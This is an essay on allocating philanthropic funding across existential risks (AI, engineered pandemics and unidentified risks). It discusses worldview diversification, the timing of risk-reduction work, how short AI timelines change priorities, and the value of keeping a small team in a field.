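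One objection to splitting across worldviews is that it takes resources from the best option. A philanthropist can't go bankrupt by failing to do good, so they don't need to hedge as an investor would. If one worldview looks 10,000 times better than the others, even a small chance that it is right could justify giving it everything.

Karnofsky replies that returns diminish. He roughly guessed that, for causes such as AI risk, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose one share of money achieves 5 units of good under the best of ten worldviews and 1 unit under each of the others. Putting all ten shares into the best one achieves 5 × 2 = 10 units, while giving each worldview one share achieves 5 + 9 = 14. Concentrating achieves more once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, so the reply works only for options of broadly similar value, as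 he acknowledges.

He also imagines people with different values making a deal before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money should support everyone's main causes. If his guess about returns is right, the rich person would lose about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and each of the others would gain a great deal.

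These arguments support an even split between AI and pandemics less than they might seem to. Both hazards belong mostly to the same worldview, and a funder can compare work on them by how much it reduces existential risk. The claim that values can't be compared helps a funder decide how much money to give to catastrophic risk as a whole. To spread that money across hazards, the funder needs another reason, such as diminishing returns.

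Separate pots can also cause a funder to miss good projects. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that separate pots imply inconsistent relative values, though he says he has little insight into how Open Philanthropy worked. Pandemic projects could be especially likely to be missed because they serve two worldviews. Suppose a $10 million project would save 1,500 lives and lower extinction risk by 0.005 percentage points. To get $10 million, a project must save 2,000 lives under the health pot's standard or lower extinction risk by 0.01 points under the catastrophic risk pot's standard, so it gets funding from neither. But by those same standards, the lives saved are worth $7.5 million and the risk reduction is worth $5 million, which together is more than the project costs. A funder whose pots could share costs would fund it.

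Karnofsky didn't recommend any of this to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people should begin with work on direction and growth and leave most research on specific risks until later, because they cannot predict the distant future well. Someone who spends a decade on one approach to AI safety may find that another approach, or another risk, mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

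Other work gains from an early start. If a community is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner helps more, and people who learn a skill early can use it for longer. Recruiting compounds because some recruits bring in others, so an hour spent on it early could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so adding researchers later can't fully make up for a late start.

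Ord recommended this emphasis for about a decade, which has now passed. When he wrote, surveyed experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. His median is now 2038 for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of science. By his reasoning, AI safety should have moved a long way towards specific research, while the search for unidentified risks, which hardly has a field yet, is still at the stage of recruiting people and choosing a direction.

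Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to do some specific work early. If a danger arrives soon, only the people working now can do anything about it. If it arrives later, many others will have worked on it by then, and one more unit of work will add less. He compares AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that:

value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on later AI = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of how well-aimed today's work is) × (total work on later AI ÷ total work on early AI)

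The median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, preparing for early AI is about three times as valuable as preparing for later AI, even though the researchers thought early AI much less likely. But only five people estimated the last ratio, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, preparing for later AI would be about twice as valuable.

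Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a field that is 1% larger now stays 1% larger. In this model, the date of the danger no longer matters, and work on later AI is about 1.5 times as valuable. He expects the truth to lie between the two models. The first better fits spending on a direct project, while the second better fits spending on recruitment.

### If AI may arrive within five years

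Raising the chance that AI arrives within five years from 20% to 60% increases AI's share of direct work, but less than threefold, because work done now also helps if AI arrives later. Ord's estimate in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) is about 20%. Suppose ten times as much work will have gone into a later danger by the time it arrives, as in Cotton-Barratt's median. Work done now then counts fully against danger in the next five years and only a tenth as much against later danger.

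Keep Ord's 10% for AI whenever it arrives, and spread his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics evenly over the century, so that 5% of it falls in the next five years. With a 20% chance of early AI, the weights are:

- AI: 0.10 × (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 0.028
- Engineered pandemics: 0.033 × (0.05 + 0.95/10) = 0.0048

Unidentified risks get the same weight as pandemics. At 60%, the weight for AI rises to 0.064. The splits below assume logarithmic returns and equal tractability.

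| Assumption | AI | Engineered pandemics | Unidentified risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing ignored | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% chance of AI within five years | 74% | 13% | 13% |
| 60% chance | 87% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 60% chance, and a third of pandemic risk also falls in those years | 78% | 16% | 6% |

The last row matters because advanced AI could make biological weapons easier to build. If it does, pandemics should get a larger share when advanced AI is close than when it is probably far away. The split also differs between recruitment and direct work. If growth lasts as Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes, the money for building fields should stay near 60/20/20 whatever the timing.

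### AI now, unknown risks later?

Unknown risks may not deserve much specific work today, even if some people are right that AI will be the largest risk for the next twenty years and unknown technologies the largest in the more distant future. People in 2060 will see the dangers of 2070 far better than anyone can now, and more people will probably be working on the problem. If all the unforeseen risk lay more than five years away, its share in the 20% case would fall from 13% to about 9%.

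That remaining share should go mostly to things that stay useful whatever the danger turns out to be, such as trained people, influence with governments and a small team that investigates warnings. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* points out that the right work differs between time frames even for a single hazard, so a balanced portfolio has to cover several time frames. The view also fails if AI makes the unknown dangers arrive sooner, since they would then fall within the next twenty years.

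### When do short timelines justify dropping other work?

A project that produces results only after five years loses about 20% of its expected value if there is a 20% chance that AI arrives first and makes it useless. It is still the better choice if it would otherwise do more than 1.25 times as much good as a quick project. At a 60% chance, it has to do more than 2.5 times as much. Many long projects meet even the higher threshold, because a new institution or research field can do many times more good than a quick report. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years would still choose it about half the time after accounting for when AI might arrive. Quick work has the further advantage of being done while fewer people are working on AI safety than probably will be later.

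Other work can stay useful after the deadline for AI research has passed. Alignment research that finishes after a hostile system takes over is worthless, but masks bought this year would still protect people from a pathogen designed with AI's help in 2032. Short timelines are a better reason to drop a slow laboratory project that AI might soon do in weeks than to stop buying masks. They are a poor reason for the virologist to retrain, because with only five useful years left, three years of retraining and two of AI work would produce 10 units of good, compared with 20 from staying in pandemics.

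Acting as if AI will certainly arrive soon has another drawback if it doesn't. By 2035 the leading companies, the American government and the supply of chips may all have changed, so plans built around today's could fail. The public may also have stopped listening to people whose predicted year passed without it. Ord thinks governments still hedge too little against early AI, while the community already hedges strongly and may even be betting on it. Governments and the community therefore need different advice, even if they share the same forecast.

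Toby Ord doesn't think each person has to hedge across AGI timelines (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). People who can achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade shouldn't give it up. The community should make sure that somebody covers each plausible time frame. Since nobody is in charge of the community, this mostly falls to large funders and careers advisers, who can see where people are concentrated.

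### What a community loses by leaving a field

Closing a programme saves its budget at once, but starting it again takes years. The specialists find other jobs, and some won't come back to a funder that has dropped them before. Officials who trusted a particular adviser move on, and their successors have never met anyone from the field. Younger people stop training for the field. Coefficient Giving lists the ability to change course among its reasons for working in several areas, and says its views have changed significantly over the past decade.

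Keeping this option needn't cost much. Karnofsky found a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on a cause, with one to three others who knew it well enough to give informed feedback. He expected rapidly diminishing returns after that. Four such people at $250,000 each, plus $1 million for small grants to outside specialists, would cost $2 million a year.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the community will want to return to the field, and that rebuilding from nothing takes four years. The small team is then worth its cost if avoiding that delay is worth at least $40 million. A programme the size of Coefficient Giving's in biosecurity in 2025 ($65 million a year) would do $260 million of work in four years. If postponing that work reduces its value by more than about 15%, the team is worth its cost. This seems likely for pandemics, because the community might be returning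 in response to an outbreak that has already begun.

The same reasoning doesn't justify keeping every programme at its present size. Retaining four people and a few outside specialists preserves most of the option to expand later, and a fiftieth grant adds little. Preserving that option also matters less in fields that others would keep alive. Universities and health agencies will go on training virologists whatever the community does, but few of them employ anyone to plan for a pandemic that could end civilisation, so it matters more to keep those planners.
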